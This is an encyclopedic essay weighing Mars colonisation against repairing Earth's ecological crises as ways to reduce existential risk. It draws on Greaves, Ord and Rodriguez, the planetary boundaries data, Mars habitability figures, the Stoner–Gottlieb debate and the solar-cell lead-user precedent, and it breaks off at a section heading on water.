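# Colonising Mars and solving Earth's ecological crises: complementary or competing ways to reduce existential risk

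## What is being compared, and what "complementary" and "competing" mean here

The colonisation of Mars is a proposal to found permanent human settlements on the planet. Its supporters give many reasons, including science and adventure. They also argue that it would help humanity survive, because people living on two planets would not die out if one planet were lost. The American rocket company SpaceX has made roughly this its stated mission. Meanwhile, scientists have documented several ecological crises on Earth: climate change, biodiversity loss, and the disruption of nutrient cycles, fresh water, land and oceans. People also have many motives for working to end these crises, and some do so to protect humanity's long-term future. The two projects therefore partly share a goal, and they draw on the same pool of money, engineers and political attention. Space advocates and environmentalists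 have long argued over whether one project helps or hinders the other, and they often mean different things by helping and hindering.

### Extinction, collapse and risk factors

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) reaches something close to this by revising a simpler definition, which equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of the human species. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so Greaves limits the definition to *premature* extinction. Greaves also would not count it as an existential catastrophe if Earth became uninhabitable while humans led comparably good lives on other planets. The revised definition, "the premature extinction of Earth-originating,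 intelligent, sentient life", still leaves out some outcomes that look about as bad. Greaves lists a nuclear war or pandemic after which advanced civilisation never returns, a permanent world dictatorship, and climate change so extreme that it permanently reduces the number of people Earth can support.

The survival argument for Mars rests on the point about location. Part of the ecological argument rests on the last item in the list.

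Civilisational collapse is different from extinction. Luisa Rodriguez, whose research was funded by the Forethought Foundation, defines collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's critical systems at once (industrial farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications, government) for more than six months. Rodriguez thinks this would probably not lead to extinction. A population needs only some 100 to 1,000 people to keep enough genetic diversity to recover. Suppose a catastrophe left 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group had a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that every group died out would be 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. This calculation assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez warns that it understates the danger to the extent that they are not. Worldwide cooling, for example, would hit many groups together. Even so, Rodriguez's best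 guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

The philosopher Toby Ord counts a collapse from which nobody ever rebuilds as one of the three main types of existential catastrophe, according to the EA Forum's reference entry *Civilizational collapse*.

A risk factor is a condition that makes existential catastrophes likelier without being one itself. Ord explains how to measure one in 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, a podcast interview from 2020. Imagine the coming century without the factor, and ask how far the total risk falls:

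size of a risk factor = total existential risk as things stand − total existential risk without the factor

Ord's main example is war between great powers. Ord put the total risk for the century at one in six and guessed that a guarantee against such wars would remove about a tenth of it, or roughly one in sixty. The contributions of different factors overlap, so they need not add up to the total. Ord used the same method to estimate climate change's contribution as a factor at between 0.1% and 1%, compared with about 0.1% as a direct cause. On this account, most of the effect is political, because warming strains relations between countries and uses up the capacity to deal with other problems. Ord called these very rough guesses and noted that researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk think climate change is a much bigger danger, largely because of such indirect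 effects. Ord has since become less worried, arguing in a 2024 update that efforts to cut emissions have lowered the risk and that temperatures now look less sensitive to emissions than people had feared.

These numbers are not reliable enough to support firm conclusions, but they allow a comparison of two very different projects by how much each reduces total risk. That comparison leaves out a great deal. Warming that never threatens civilisation can still cause enormous suffering, and most of the reasons for preventing warming have nothing to do with extinction.

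### The state of the planet

Scientists often describe the ecological crises together using the planetary boundaries framework, introduced in 2009. The boundaries are estimated limits for nine Earth-system processes, beyond which the risk of large, hard-to-reverse change rises. The benchmark is the Holocene, the roughly 11,700 years of fairly steady conditions in which people developed farming and built cities.

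Humanity has now crossed seven of the nine, according to PIK's *Planetary Health Check* (2026), the yearly assessment by the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research in Germany. The count stood at six in 2023, and ocean acidification became the seventh in 2025. Sangomla (2026), in *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, sorts them by severity. Four are in the high-risk zone:

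- climate change
- biosphere integrity, which covers the loss of species and of working ecosystems
- biogeochemical flows, chiefly nitrogen and phosphorus from fertiliser
- novel entities, meaning synthetic chemicals, plastics and the like

Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification have exceeded their limits by smaller margins. The ozone layer and fine particles in the air remain within safe limits worldwide, although the ozone layer's recovery has slowed and particle levels in South Asia have exceeded the regional limit.

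Thompson (2026) reports in *9 ‘boundaries’ keep Earth livable. We’ve breached 7 of them* that all seven crossed boundaries are at their worst recorded values. For example, the air held about 280 parts per million of carbon dioxide before industrialisation, and many scientists regard 350 as the safe limit. The level has now reached 426, so the rise so far is about twice what the limit allows.

Crossing a planetary boundary makes a departure from Holocene conditions more likely, but not certain. In remarks that Thompson quotes, Katherine Richardson, an Earth systems scientist at the University of Copenhagen, compared it to high blood pressure, which raises the chance of a heart attack without guaranteeing one. People could survive such a departure. Ord looked at climate models with up to about 20 degrees of warming and still found substantial habitable areas, and told 80,000 Hours that even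 ten degrees would leave Earth much more habitable than Mars. The crossing of seven of the nine boundaries is therefore a strong reason to repair Earth but, taken alone, a poor reason to move to Mars, where any safety would come from being separate from Earth.

### Mars as a place to live

The Mars column below follows ESA's *Facts about Mars*, from the European Space Agency. The Earth column gives standard round values.

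| | Mars | Earth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air pressure at the surface | 6.35 millibars | about 1,013 millibars at sea level |
| Main gases | 95% carbon dioxide, 0.13% oxygen | 78% nitrogen, 21% oxygen |
| Average temperature | −55°C (range −133°C to +27°C) | about 15°C |
| Gravity | 3.71 m/s² | 9.81 m/s² |
| Length of day | 24 hours 37 minutes | 24 hours |
| Length of year | 687 Earth days | 365 days |

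Mars has a day about as long as Earth's and a surface area about equal to all the land on Earth. Most other conditions there are hostile. Martian air pressure is a tenth of the roughly 63 millibars below which water boils at body temperature, so every home and vehicle has to be a sealed pressure vessel and every walk outside needs a suit. Gravity is 38% of Earth's, and nobody knows whether children would grow up healthy in it.

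Radiation is easier to quantify because NASA's Curiosity rover carried a detector. It measured an average of 1.8 millisieverts a day from galactic cosmic rays during the flight, according to NASA JPL's *Data From NASA Rover’s Voyage to Mars Aids Planning*, and about 0.64 a day on the surface, as Scientific American reported. NASA JPL's *Radiation Exposure Comparisons with Mars Trip Calculation* (2013) uses such measurements to estimate a dose of about 1 sievert for a mission of 180 days out, 500 days on Mars and 180 days back. At the daily rates above, each flight adds 324 millisieverts and the stay adds 320, for a total of 968. One sievert, accumulated over time, is associated with a 5% increase in the risk of fatal cancer. NASA's career limit for astronauts in low Earth orbit was then a 3% increase.

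Those figures are for a visitor. A settler on the open surface would receive about a sievert of radiation every four years and three months, so a child born there would pass the visitor's total before turning five. Designers therefore tend to put Mars habitats under a thick layer of soil or ice, and settlers would spend most of their lives beneath it.

Martian soil contains perchlorates, which are salts of chlorine and oxygen. NASA astrobiologist Chris McKay told Space.com that they are toxic to people because they interfere with the thyroid gland. Landers have measured them at two sites, and chlorine readings suggest they could be present all over the planet. Farmers on Mars would have to remove them from the soil or grow crops without it.

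Then there is the distance. A flight takes about six months, and ships cannot leave whenever they like, because an economical route needs the two planets in the right positions. Earth circles the Sun in 365.25 days and Mars in 687, so the same arrangement comes round every

1 ÷ (1/365.25 − 1/687) ≈ 780 days,

or about 26 months. If a vital machine broke just after a launch window closed, the spare part would arrive some 32 months later.

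### A visit, a base and a colony

"Going to Mars" can mean any of three things. A visit is an expedition that returns to Earth, such as the 860-day mission in the radiation estimate. A base has residents, perhaps permanent ones, but depends on shipments from Earth, much as Antarctic research stations depend on supplies from other continents. A self-sustaining colony would survive indefinitely if every shipment from Earth stopped.

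Only the colony protects humanity against the loss of Earth. A base with enough stores to last through two missed launch windows could survive for a little over four years after Earth's industry disappeared. Its residents would then run short of something they could not make, such as a medicine, a pump seal or a computer chip, and they too would die.

A base is worse off than that, because a collapse of the kind Rodriguez describes, though far short of extinction, would stop the shipments. On Earth, Rodriguez expects tens of millions of people or more to live through the milder versions by hunting, gathering and subsistence farming. Mars has no such fallback, since its residents must manufacture the air they breathe. The base would therefore die in a disaster that people on Earth survived, which weakens it as a backup. A settlement that makes 99% of its supplies by weight is still a base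 if the other 1% includes anything it cannot live without.

Under Greaves's definition, a colony would have to be able to develop as well as survive to prevent an existential catastrophe. If a few thousand people kept themselves alive underground but could never grow in number or return to Earth, they would have averted extinction, but humanity would still have suffered a permanent and drastic loss of its prospects.

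### Helping and competing

The two aims are complementary if progress on one makes the other easier to reach, or if together they protect humanity better than either would alone. The most popular argument that they are complementary concerns technology. Settlers would have to recycle their air and water, grow food in very little space and waste almost nothing, and the equipment for that might be useful on a crowded Earth. Using equipment, methods or knowledge developed for space on Earth is called technology transfer. Technology could also go from Earth to Mars, since a colony would need the solar panels and batteries that people on Earth are building anyway.

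The two projects can also be complementary by addressing different risks. Ecological repair makes some disasters on Earth less likely, while a colony would preserve humanity after certain disasters that repair cannot prevent, such as an asteroid impact. A settlement would also depend on a prosperous and stable Earth for as long as it needed shipments. This dependence gives people who want a colony a reason to care for Earth, but it isn't a reason to want a colony.

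Colonising Mars and solving Earth's ecological crises compete most obviously for money and talent. The opportunity cost of a Mars programme is the value of the best alternative use of the same money, people or time. Its size depends on what they would otherwise have been used for, since money not spent on Mars may go to weapons or yachts rather than wetland restoration. The two aims could also compete for public will. Insurers use the term "moral hazard" when people take less care because they expect to be protected from the consequences, and some critics fear that the promise of a second planet would make people take less care of Earth. A stronger objection is that settling space could do direct harm. If it created new dangers, such as new weapons or wars between worlds, a colony could leave humanity less safe even if it cost nothing.

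Two aims can compete for money and talent but be complementary in the protection they provide. For example, a cyclist with £50 can buy new brakes or a helmet but not both, even though having both would be safest. Suppose the chance of a serious crash over the next few years is 10%, one such crash in ten is fatal, new brakes would halve the chance of a crash, and a helmet would halve the chance that a crash is fatal. The risk of death is then 1% with neither, 0.5% with either one, and 0.25% with both.

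Ecological repair is like the brakes and a colony is like the helmet, except that a colony would save the species, not the people on Earth at the time. In the example, whichever measure is added second removes only half as much risk as it would have removed alone. The fact that the two guard against different things therefore does not prove that both deserve money now. That depends on what each costs and how soon it would take effect. A change in behaviour can also cancel the benefit. If the helmet made the cyclist so careless that the chance of a crash doubled to 20%, the risk of death would return to 1%.

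## The case for Mars as a second home for humanity

Advocates of settling another planet describe a self-sustaining colony as insurance for the species, since its people could carry on after a disaster killed everyone on Earth, and perhaps one day resettle it. Such a colony would be expensive and may never be needed, but it would protect against the loss of all future generations.

Mars is the usual choice mainly because the other candidates are worse. The philosopher Joseph Gottlieb compares several in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk* (2019). The Moon has days that last about four weeks, temperature swings of more than 300°C and almost no air. Floating habitats some 50 km above Venus would have Earth-like pressure, but the raw materials would lie far below in extreme heat. A space station near the Moon would be cramped and would probably need constant supplies from Earth, which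 a second home must be able to do without. Mars at least has plenty of water ice and an atmosphere that settlers could compress to fill their buildings.

### From Halle to the SpaceX prospectus

People argued that settling space would protect humanity from extinction before Elon Musk founded SpaceX in 2002, though the threats they cite have changed over the decades. Louis Halle, a former US State Department official, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 1980 that space settlements would allow humanity to survive a nuclear war. The astronomer Carl Sagan also worried about asteroids and comets, and argued in his 1994 book *Pale Blue Dot* that any civilisation must go into space to last. In 2006 the physicist Stephen Hawking named sudden global warming, nuclear war and engineered viruses as reasons to spread beyond Earth. Musk says people can either stay on Earth until something drives them extinct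 or become a spacefaring species.

Sagan, Hawking and Musk have called for protecting Earth as well as establishing a second home. Sagan testified to the US Congress about the greenhouse effect in 1985, and wrote in *Pale Blue Dot* that people had nowhere else to migrate in the near future. Hawking condemned the US decision in 2017 to leave the Paris climate agreement, and Musk resigned from two presidential advisory councils over it. Musk also runs Tesla, which makes electric cars and batteries.

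SpaceX made this argument to investors in its amended prospectus of 3 June 2026, for its first public offering of shares. The company said that living on one planet exposes humanity to threats that are "unpredictable and uncontrollable on a planetary scale", and that moving beyond Earth would ensure "species-level redundancy". In engineering, redundancy means including spare parts that take over when the main ones fail. SpaceX also wrote, "We do not want humans to have the same fate as dinosaurs." But an asteroid strike like the one that killed the dinosaurs is a weak example of an uncontrollable threat, because astronomers now track large asteroids, and in 2022 NASA changed the orbit of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it.

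The SpaceX board has also tied Musk's pay to the colony. On 13 January 2026 it approved an award of 1 billion restricted shares in 15 instalments. Each instalment vests only if SpaceX has established a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants and reached that instalment's market-value target. The targets range from $500 billion to $7.5 trillion. On 22 June Fortune (2026) valued Musk's existing stake of roughly 5 billion shares at about $825 billion. At that share price, the award would be worth about $165 billion.

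This is an extraordinary condition, but it is weak evidence that SpaceX will build the kind of colony the insurance argument calls for. Musk can vote the shares before the condition is met, even if no one ever lands on Mars. As the prospectus describes it, the condition also requires only that the colony be permanent and large, so a city of a million people that still depended on shipments from Earth would be enough to release the shares.

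SpaceX also spends most of its money on things other than Mars. In 2025 it spent $3.0 billion on research and development for Starship, the rocket it intends for Mars, which will also launch its satellites. Capital spending on its artificial intelligence business was $12.7 billion that year. According to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Pricing of Initial Public Offering* (2026), the company offered 555,555,555 shares at $135 each, or about $75 billion. Buyers of those shares were funding a satellite and AI company that hopes to pay for a colony later.

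### Stoner's objection

In *Humans Should Not Colonize Mars* (2017), the philosopher Ian Stoner argues that any human settlement of Mars would conflict with beliefs most people already hold. One is that scientists should not destroy something to study it if they can avoid it. In 1964 Donald Currey, a graduate student, cut down a bristlecone pine in Nevada to retrieve a stuck drill. He then counted 4,844 rings and realised that the tree had been the oldest known living organism on Earth. The story caused widespread outrage. Likewise, archaeologists who want to see the jewellery inside a mummy's wrappings should use a CT scanner, even if unwrapping it would be cheaper and attract a crowd.

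From such cases Stoner draws a principle of scientific conservation. Destructive or significantly invasive study of an object of scientific interest is permissible only when two conditions hold:

- the study does not threaten the scientific or other value of the object
- no adequate alternative to invasive study is available

The principle is *pro tanto*, meaning it gives a genuine reason that a weightier reason can override. Stoner accepts, for example, that a vaccine saving millions of lives would probably override it.

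Settlers on Mars would violate both conditions. Human bodies are full of bacteria, yeasts and fungi, and some of Earth's organisms are very hardy. Spores of a common soil fungus have remained viable for nearly two years on the outside of the International Space Station. If such organisms spread on Mars, scientists might never be able to tell whether the planet had life of its own. Robots are an adequate alternative, since engineers can clean them far more thoroughly than people, and crews orbiting Mars could steer them. Stoner concludes that colonising Mars is wrong unless something more important outweighs the damage.

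Stoner gives two reasons for rejecting human survival as a justification for colonising Mars. First, a colony would protect against few threats. A nearby supernova could destroy both planets, and settlers would bring the human capacity for war and environmental destruction with them. A colony would help only with natural disasters confined to Earth, such as the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. Stoner doubts that even this would wipe out humans, who can make things like blankets to keep warm. Second, better protection is available. Governments could find and deflect asteroids, and store seeds and knowledge in hardened sites. Stoner believes these measures would cost less than a colony and work better, and that an extra dollar would not do more good on Mars at any realistic budget. After another impact of the same size, Earth would still have oxygen, adequate air pressure and a magnetic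 field, all of which Mars lacks.

### Gottlieb's pyramids

Gottlieb grants, for the sake of argument, Stoner's principle and that a colony would violate it, but uses a series of thought experiments to argue that the value of human survival outweighs the principle.

In the thought experiment *Cure*, archaeologists discover a new pyramid near Giza. It contains a vial of elixir that offers the best chance of curing cancer. Developing the cure will cost billions of dollars, and reaching the vial will destroy the pyramid and everything else in it. Gottlieb thinks it is obviously permissible to go ahead. Cancer kills many people but does not threaten the species. If the chance to cure it outweighs the principle of scientific conservation, then the chance to save humanity from extinction surely does too.

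Stoner objects that a colony would guard against few threats, because people would carry many kinds of danger with them. Gottlieb answers that a nuclear war on Earth need not break out on Mars as well. This seems right, since the question is whether a single event would reach both planets. A family with wooden houses in two towns could lose either one to fire, but would be very unlucky to lose both in the same week. Gottlieb adds that distance would protect settlers from a pandemic on Earth, a threat that asteroid defence could not address.

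Mars might also be useful even if it made a poor refuge. In *Ingredient*, the pyramid holds one essential component of a cancer cure, and researchers still have to find the rest. Gottlieb expects most people would still approve of destroying it. By analogy, Mars could be a stepping stone to somewhere safer, such as a depot where crews turn water ice into rocket fuel. Gottlieb does not press this argument far. More distant places are harder to settle, and asteroids or the small moons of Mars might make better depots because their weak gravity makes landing and leaving cheaper.

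In *Risky Cure*, the attempt to get the elixir has only a 30% chance of success, which leaves a 70% chance of destroying the pyramid for nothing. Gottlieb suggests that most people would still try, and offers 30% as a conservative estimate of a Mars colony's chance of success. He uses a final variant, *Martian Cure*, to answer the worry that Mars matters more to science than a pyramid does. The elixir is on Mars, in an inscribed box left by an alien civilisation, and getting it out means destroying the box. Gottlieb thinks a cure for cancer would arguably justify even that.

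### What the thought experiments assume

*Cure* works because, in the story, the elixir is the best chance of a cure. Stoner denies that colonising Mars is humanity's best chance of long-term survival. Gottlieb assumes, "at least for now", that it is, and later offers some support by pointing to the wider range of threats a colony could escape. But a measure that protects against fewer threats can be worth more if it is much likelier to work. Suppose the hospital in Giza were already testing another drug that cost less, was likelier to work and required no demolition. Most people would then want to leave the pyramid alone, at least until the trial was over. Stoner says humanity is in roughly that position.

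The 30% estimate is not based on a calculation. Gottlieb discusses what success would require, including a population of perhaps 5,000 and machines that keep making breathable air, but these requirements don't yield a probability. Settlers might also need spinning maternity stations in orbit if children could not develop in Martian gravity. Gottlieb suggests that 30% might look reasonable, or even low, to someone who has thought clearly about the difficulties, but a sceptic could make the same claim about 3%.

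A more serious problem is that the 30% means different things in the two cases. In *Risky Cure*, success means curing a disease that is killing people now, whereas success on Mars means having a colony, which saves humanity only if a catastrophe later kills everyone on Earth and spares the settlers. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a catastrophe in the colony's first century is 1 in 1,000. The attempt then has a 0.3 × 0.001 chance of saving humanity in that century, or 3 in 10,000. Such a small chance might still justify the project, given what is at stake, but few people can judge whether it does from their intuitions about a 30% chance of curing cancer.

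A cancer cure and a Mars colony would also benefit different people. The cure would save patients, while a colony of a million would have room for about one in every 8,000 people now alive, and everyone else would die in the catastrophe. Gottlieb replies that people also cure cancer for the sake of those not yet born. But most of those people will exist whether or not anyone finds the cure, while a colony matters mainly because later generations might never exist without it. Philosophers disagree about whether their never existing would wrong anybody, or why it would be bad. Readers who think the loss of all future generations would be a tragedy have much more reason to accept Gottlieb's comparison than those who care only about people who will exist anyway.

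Even if the analogy succeeds, it shows only that Stoner's principle does not forbid a colony, not that a colony is a good use of money. Each story involves giving up a pyramid and billions of dollars, but Gottlieb weighs only the pyramid and leaves out the money.

Stoner's own comparison is also incomplete, because Stoner gives no figures for the claim that the next dollar would always do more good on Earth. The value of further asteroid detection falls as astronomers find more of the large asteroids, so at some point the next dollar should go to something else. That might be a colony, but it might equally be pandemic prevention.

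### Is there a duty to colonise?

Gottlieb also sketches an argument for a stronger conclusion, that people ought to colonise Mars and not merely that they may. It has two stages. The first rests on two premises:

1. People have an obligation to ensure the long-term survival of the human race.
2. If they have that obligation, they must undertake whichever feasible projects would make long-term survival most likely.

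It follows that people must undertake those projects. The second stage is that colonising Mars is one of them, so people have an obligation to colonise it.

The premise about feasible projects leaves out cost. Taken literally, it would require people to keep spending on survival until more spending could not improve the odds, and nobody believes they must do that. With a limited budget, the sensible duty is to choose the combination of projects that reduces risk the most. A Mars colony belongs in that combination only if it reduces risk by more than the projects it displaces.

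Gottlieb more or less concedes this, accepting that a full defence would ideally use evidence to assess what a colony costs and how much protection it gives, then compare the result with other measures, such as cutting nuclear stockpiles, limiting climate change and adapting to it. Gottlieb does not attempt the comparison. The sketch also does not settle why extinction would be wrong, whether other duties might override this one, or whether the duty would fall on people alive today. The most careful version of the insurance argument therefore leaves open whether Mars or Earth should come first.

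The philosopher James Schwartz defended a broader duty in his 2011 *Environmental Ethics* paper "Our Moral Obligation to Support Space Exploration". He gives three arguments based on obligations to protect the environment and to survive as a species. Space could supply resources that Earth lacks. Space technology could protect Earth's inhabitants from asteroids. And the Sun will eventually burn out, so humanity's long-term survival requires settlements around other stars.

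Schwartz's paper treats environmental protection as a reason to go into space, but its arguments aren't specific to Mars. Robots could mine or deflect asteroids without a colony, and Stoner points out that asteroids would be cheaper to mine than Mars, where cargo has to be launched out of the planet's gravity. The argument about the Sun does require colonies, but Mars orbits the same star, so it is at best a staging post. Schwartz has since asked what the rush to settle space is, in the title of a 2019 paper.

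### The long run and this century

The most sweeping claim for settlement is that a species confined to one planet is certain to die out. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), an astronomy paper about looking for alien societies, contains the reasoning. If the risk of extinction in each century is *r* and never changes, then

chance of surviving *n* centuries = (1 − *r*)^*n*,

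which falls towards zero as *n* grows, however small *r* is. The astronomer Milan Ćirković holds a similar view. Ćirković gave a 2019 reply to a critic the title "Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity". Ćirković (2022), in *The nutshell kings*, calls settlement the "best chance or even precondition" for survival, though as an assumption of that essay and not as something it sets out to prove.

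Even if human extinction is certain eventually, it can be very far off. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting about 690,000 years.

The certainty also disappears if the risk falls fast enough. Suppose it began at one in six, Ord's estimate of total existential risk for this century, and halved every century after that. Treating all of it as extinction risk, the chance of surviving every century would be

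5/6 × 11/12 × 23/24 × 47/48 × …,

which levels off at about 70%. People could in principle bring that about by making Earth safer, without any colony, at least until the planet itself became uninhabitable. Conversely, two planets with a fixed joint risk would also lose everyone in the end, only later. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* avoids this result by supposing that a civilisation keeps founding colonies faster than it loses them. That is an argument for spreading across the galaxy, and Mars would be one early step.

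The Sun's gradual brightening is a more certain threat to Earth. It will probably make the planet too hot for people in roughly a billion years, well before the Sun swells into a red giant about five billion years from now. Mars would stay cool for longer, but not for ever. Scattering to other stars might not be the safest response. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) compares migration with space habitats and with an artificial sun that would keep Earth liveable. On its analysis, groups that took years to exchange messages would drift apart and might come to fight, and this danger would outweigh the astronomical one. A civilisation that chose to migrate would therefore do best to move all at once. An artificial sun would also be dangerous, because it could fail.

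None of this is a reason to hurry. A thousand years is about a millionth of the time left before Earth overheats. Gottlieb cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calculated in 2003 that every delay in settling space loses an enormous number of possible lives. But Bostrom himself concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

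The case for settling Mars this century has to rest on dangers that humanity faces within that time. Gottlieb compares waiting to putting off buying health insurance until one is dying, and notes that a colony begun after astronomers spot a planet-killing asteroid would probably come too late. Political support can also vanish, as it did when President Nixon cancelled the Apollo programme, so a society that is able to settle Mars may later lose that ability. These are good reasons not to postpone the project indefinitely, but weaker reasons to start now, because research and smaller missions could keep the option open.

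Ćirković thinks that waiting to settle Mars until people have solved Earth's problems would mean never leaving, because Earth will always have problems. Ćirković also likens the hope that settlement will be cheaper for richer descendants to a notorious excuse for putting off action on climate change, and condemns both. The comparison is only partly fair. Carbon dioxide builds up in the air, so each year of delay makes the climate problem worse, whereas Mars will be no harder to settle in 2126 than it is today. Delaying settlement does delay protection against disasters that a colony would survive, but even a colony founded now would give no such protection until it could live without Earth.

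## The case that building for Mars helps to sustain life on Earth

A Mars colony might benefit Earth long before it could survive the loss of Earth, if the equipment that kept settlers alive also proved useful at home. This argument has an advantage over the insurance argument because the benefits would reach people alive today and would not depend on a catastrophe.

### The lead-user argument

Engineers at the German Aerospace Center set out the argument in detail in 2021. They start from the idea that settlers on the Moon or Mars would face a small-scale version of the task humanity faces on Earth. Settlers would have very few resources, so they would have to recycle whatever they used. Plants turn carbon dioxide and water into oxygen and food. The crew turns those back into carbon dioxide, water and waste, and something then has to break down the waste so that the plants can use it. Equipment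 or living systems that do this work are called closed-loop life support. A lasting habitat would also have to make and repair its own clothes, tools and building parts, because anything it couldn't make would have to be shipped in.

The engineers express the likeness with a standard equation from ecological economics:

I = P × C × T

Environmental impact (I) is the product of the number of people (P), the goods each person consumes (C), and the natural resources used up per unit of goods (T). If T were zero, a crew could consume as much as it liked without doing any damage. Every physical process loses something, so T never reaches zero, and a habitat whose residents keep consuming more will eventually run short. The same holds for Earth. While the population grows, C or T has to fall to keep the impact level, and life-support research is a way of trying to lower T.

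The other half of the argument is that a space agency can fund inventions that might otherwise go undeveloped. A lead user has a need before the wider market does, and so pays for early solutions. Formula 1 teams, for example, buy aerodynamics and engine parts that ordinary drivers get years later. Many inventions fail in what engineers call the valley of death, the stage between a working principle and a product that anyone will buy. As a lead user, a space agency can fund an invention through this stage because its crew would die without it. Suppose there are four promising ways to purify water, and sustainable development funders can afford to develop two. If a third is light enough for a spacecraft, a space agency may pay to develop it, which would give people on Earth three.

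The German team expects help with six of the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals: those on hunger, clean water, clean energy, sustainable cities, responsible consumption and production, and international partnerships. It also acknowledges that technology can't bring about the social changes the goals require, that progress on one goal can set back another, and that equipment designed for trained astronauts has to work for people with no specialist to call. It warns of rebound effects too, as when farmers who learned to irrigate each field with less water have irrigated more land and used more water in total.

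The team estimates that civil space programmes spent $11.6 billion on human spaceflight in 2018, including roughly $4 billion on new technology. The UN puts the shortfall in funding for the Sustainable Development Goals in developing countries at $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion a year. The $4 billion is about 0.15% of that, and much of it pays for equipment such as capsules and heat shields. Spaceflight therefore adds very little as extra funding, and the argument depends on a few inventions spreading very widely.

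One of the team's own candidates, harvesting energy from industrial lighting, does not withstand scrutiny. The team calculates that it could avoid 3.2 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, but only by assuming that collectors could recover all the electricity the lamps consume. By the team's own figures, a square metre of collector produces about one watt under artificial light, and switching off unneeded lamps would avoid more emissions.

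### Environmentalists and settlers as allies

In *Space on Earth*, the microbiologist Charles Cockell argues more broadly that people who protect the environment and people who explore space share a single goal, "to ensure humanity has a home" (quoted in Whitesides, 2007, *Book Review*). In *Answers to planet's ills are out of this world*, Cockell (2006) points out that environmentalists like to call the planet Spaceship Earth, and that people who plan real spaceships also worry about recycling, clean air and water, and enough food. Cockell fears that if the two groups stay apart, settlers might write Earth off and environmentalists might dismiss space as a toy for the rich.

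Most of Cockell's evidence comes from satellites and probes. Satellites monitor rainforest fires and help to protect the boundaries of national parks. British scientists discovered the ozone hole with a ground instrument in Antarctica, but satellites mapped it, and the maps informed the policy that is now allowing it to recover. Probes to Venus and Mars showed how badly a planet's climate can turn out. These are large services to Earth, but machines perform all of them and would continue to do so if nobody ever lived on Mars.

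Cockell also looks to asteroids for metals, giving an estimate that easily mined iron on Earth will last about 300 years and that the asteroids hold enough for 300 million years. But the ecological crises come mostly from where people put their waste and what they do to the land, not from a shortage of iron. Cockell further suggests that polluting industry might one day move off the planet. That would address these causes, but only if launching the factories and returning the goods became very cheap and clean.

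Jacob Haqq-Misra, an astrobiologist at the Blue Marble Space Institute of Science, thinks that people already have the technology to solve climate change and other global problems, and lack the moral insight to use it. Haqq-Misra (2014), in *The Transformative Value of Liberating Mars*, looks for that insight in transformative experiences, which change what people want in ways they could not have predicted. One example is a concert violinist who goes to an improvised rock concert against her will, and then gives up classical music for jazz. A second civilisation might do something similar for the whole of humanity, as long as it was not a copy of the first. Haqq-Misra therefore proposes that people "liberate" Mars before anyone lands there, under five rules:

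- Settlers give up their citizenship on Earth, and may not represent earthly interests or acquire wealth on Earth.
- Governments, companies and individuals on Earth may not trade with Mars or interfere in its development.
- Scientists from Earth may work there and share research only where this does not disturb the new civilisation.
- Only Martians decide how to use Martian land.
- Anything brought from Earth belongs to Mars for good, and nobody on Earth may demand resources in return.

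If a SpaceX crew arrived first, its members would owe the company nothing. When a Chinese crew followed, the two groups would have to work out for themselves how to share land and settle disputes. They might develop laws or forms of ownership that people on Earth would want to copy.

It is hard to see who would pay for this. Earth could send gifts to keep a young settlement from starving, but the donors would get no trade, land or control in return. Haqq-Misra (2025) explains in *Sovereignty on Mars* that, under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, equipment still belongs to whoever launched it, so the owners would have to give it away willingly. Haqq-Misra calls the scheme "admittedly idealistic", acknowledges that nobody may ever adopt it, and doubts that spacefaring states will accept any new space treaty.

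Timing is also a problem, because a society takes generations to develop institutions worth copying, and governments have decades at most to cut emissions. The lessons might not apply on Earth either. One malicious person with a drill could kill everyone in a sealed settlement, so Martians might accept surveillance that would be intolerable on Earth. Haqq-Misra sees no rush to settle Mars, which fits the proposal's strength as advice on how to found a colony if people found one for other reasons. If the proposal's premise is right, a lack of good recycling equipment is not what prevents people from solving Earth's ecological crises.

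### Solar cells

The lead-user argument has one excellent precedent. Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, built the first practical solar cell in 1954 but found hardly any buyers. In 1958 the US satellite Vanguard 1 carried solar cells into orbit. They cost about $100 per watt, against about 50 cents for ordinary power sources on the ground, but a satellite that relied on batteries alone was heavy and soon lost power. Space programmes kept buying the cells, which began to appear on navigation buoys in the 1970s. Oil companies, including Exxon, invested in solar cells after the 1973 oil crisis. The world's solar capacity grew from about 5 gigawatts in 2005 to almost 230 in 2015, and is now more than 2,000.

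Bell Labs would have invented the solar cell even without satellites, because it wanted to power telephone equipment in remote places. But satellites were the cell's only serious customer for about fifteen years, and much of the early work on its efficiency and durability would not have been done without them.

The price of solar power fell mainly for reasons other than its use in space. In the early 1970s Solar Power Corporation, which Exxon financed, cut the price to about $20 per watt by abandoning the standards that space required and using silicon wafers that electronics firms had rejected. Later, subsidies in Japan and Germany created a mass market, and Chinese factories supplied it. A fair guess is that its use in space still gave solar power a head start of several years, perhaps a decade, which is a lot for a technology this important to the climate.

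Vanguard 1, however, was an uncrewed satellite weighing about 1.5 kg. Its success is much stronger evidence that space programmes can be good lead users than that a human settlement would be one. The life-support record is a better guide to whether a settlement would be.

### Water from Antarctica to Roland-Garros

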